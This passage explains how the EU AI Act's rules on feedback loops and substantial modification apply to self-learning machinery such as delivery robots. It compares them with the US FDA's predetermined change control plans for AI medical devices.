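EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments under the two laws. How much protection remains will depend on what the Commission writes.

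Two of the AI Act's rules matter most for updating. One is Article 15(4), which covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must deal with any loops that remain. The delivery robot that retrains on its own successful trips, and so drives more boldly each week, arguably has such a loop.

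Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning, a change does not count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The 2026 amendment did not change either rule.

The Commission's new requirements for machinery must reflect Article 15, so the rule on feedback loops should apply to delivery robots by August 2028. Article 43 is not on the list of provisions to carry over, so the test for machinery will probably still be whether the manufacturer foresaw or planned the change. That test is looser than requiring the manufacturer to have described the change to an assessor in advance.

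A manufacturer could easily describe gains in advance by stating the range in which each will stay and attaching the proof of the robot's speed limit. If a network has billions of parameters, no one can list their future values, so the manufacturer can only describe the training procedure, the tests and the range of performance it will accept. An assessor then has to judge whether this description is specific enough.

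### Change plans for US medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without submitting a new application for each one.

According to FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 for devices that use AI, a plan for changing a device should have three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second is a protocol for making them, covering data, retraining, tests and their pass marks, and how updates reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will control the risks. A change that fails its tests should not go into service, and the device must keep its intended use.

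Both the FDA's procedure and the AI Act let a manufacturer get future changes approved in advance. The FDA's procedure is more explicit about method, because the regulator reviews the tests each later version must pass. The Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification contains no protocol for approving changes in advance.

A robot that delivers lunches is not a medical device, so it needs no such plan, but a hospital could use the same format. The description would give the permitted range for each gain. The protocol would set out the staged emergencies, the shadow run, the week on one robot, and the result that would trigger a rollback. The risk assessment would cover robots passing closer to people or getting stuck between them. Carrying blood samples would be a new purpose and would need a new plan.
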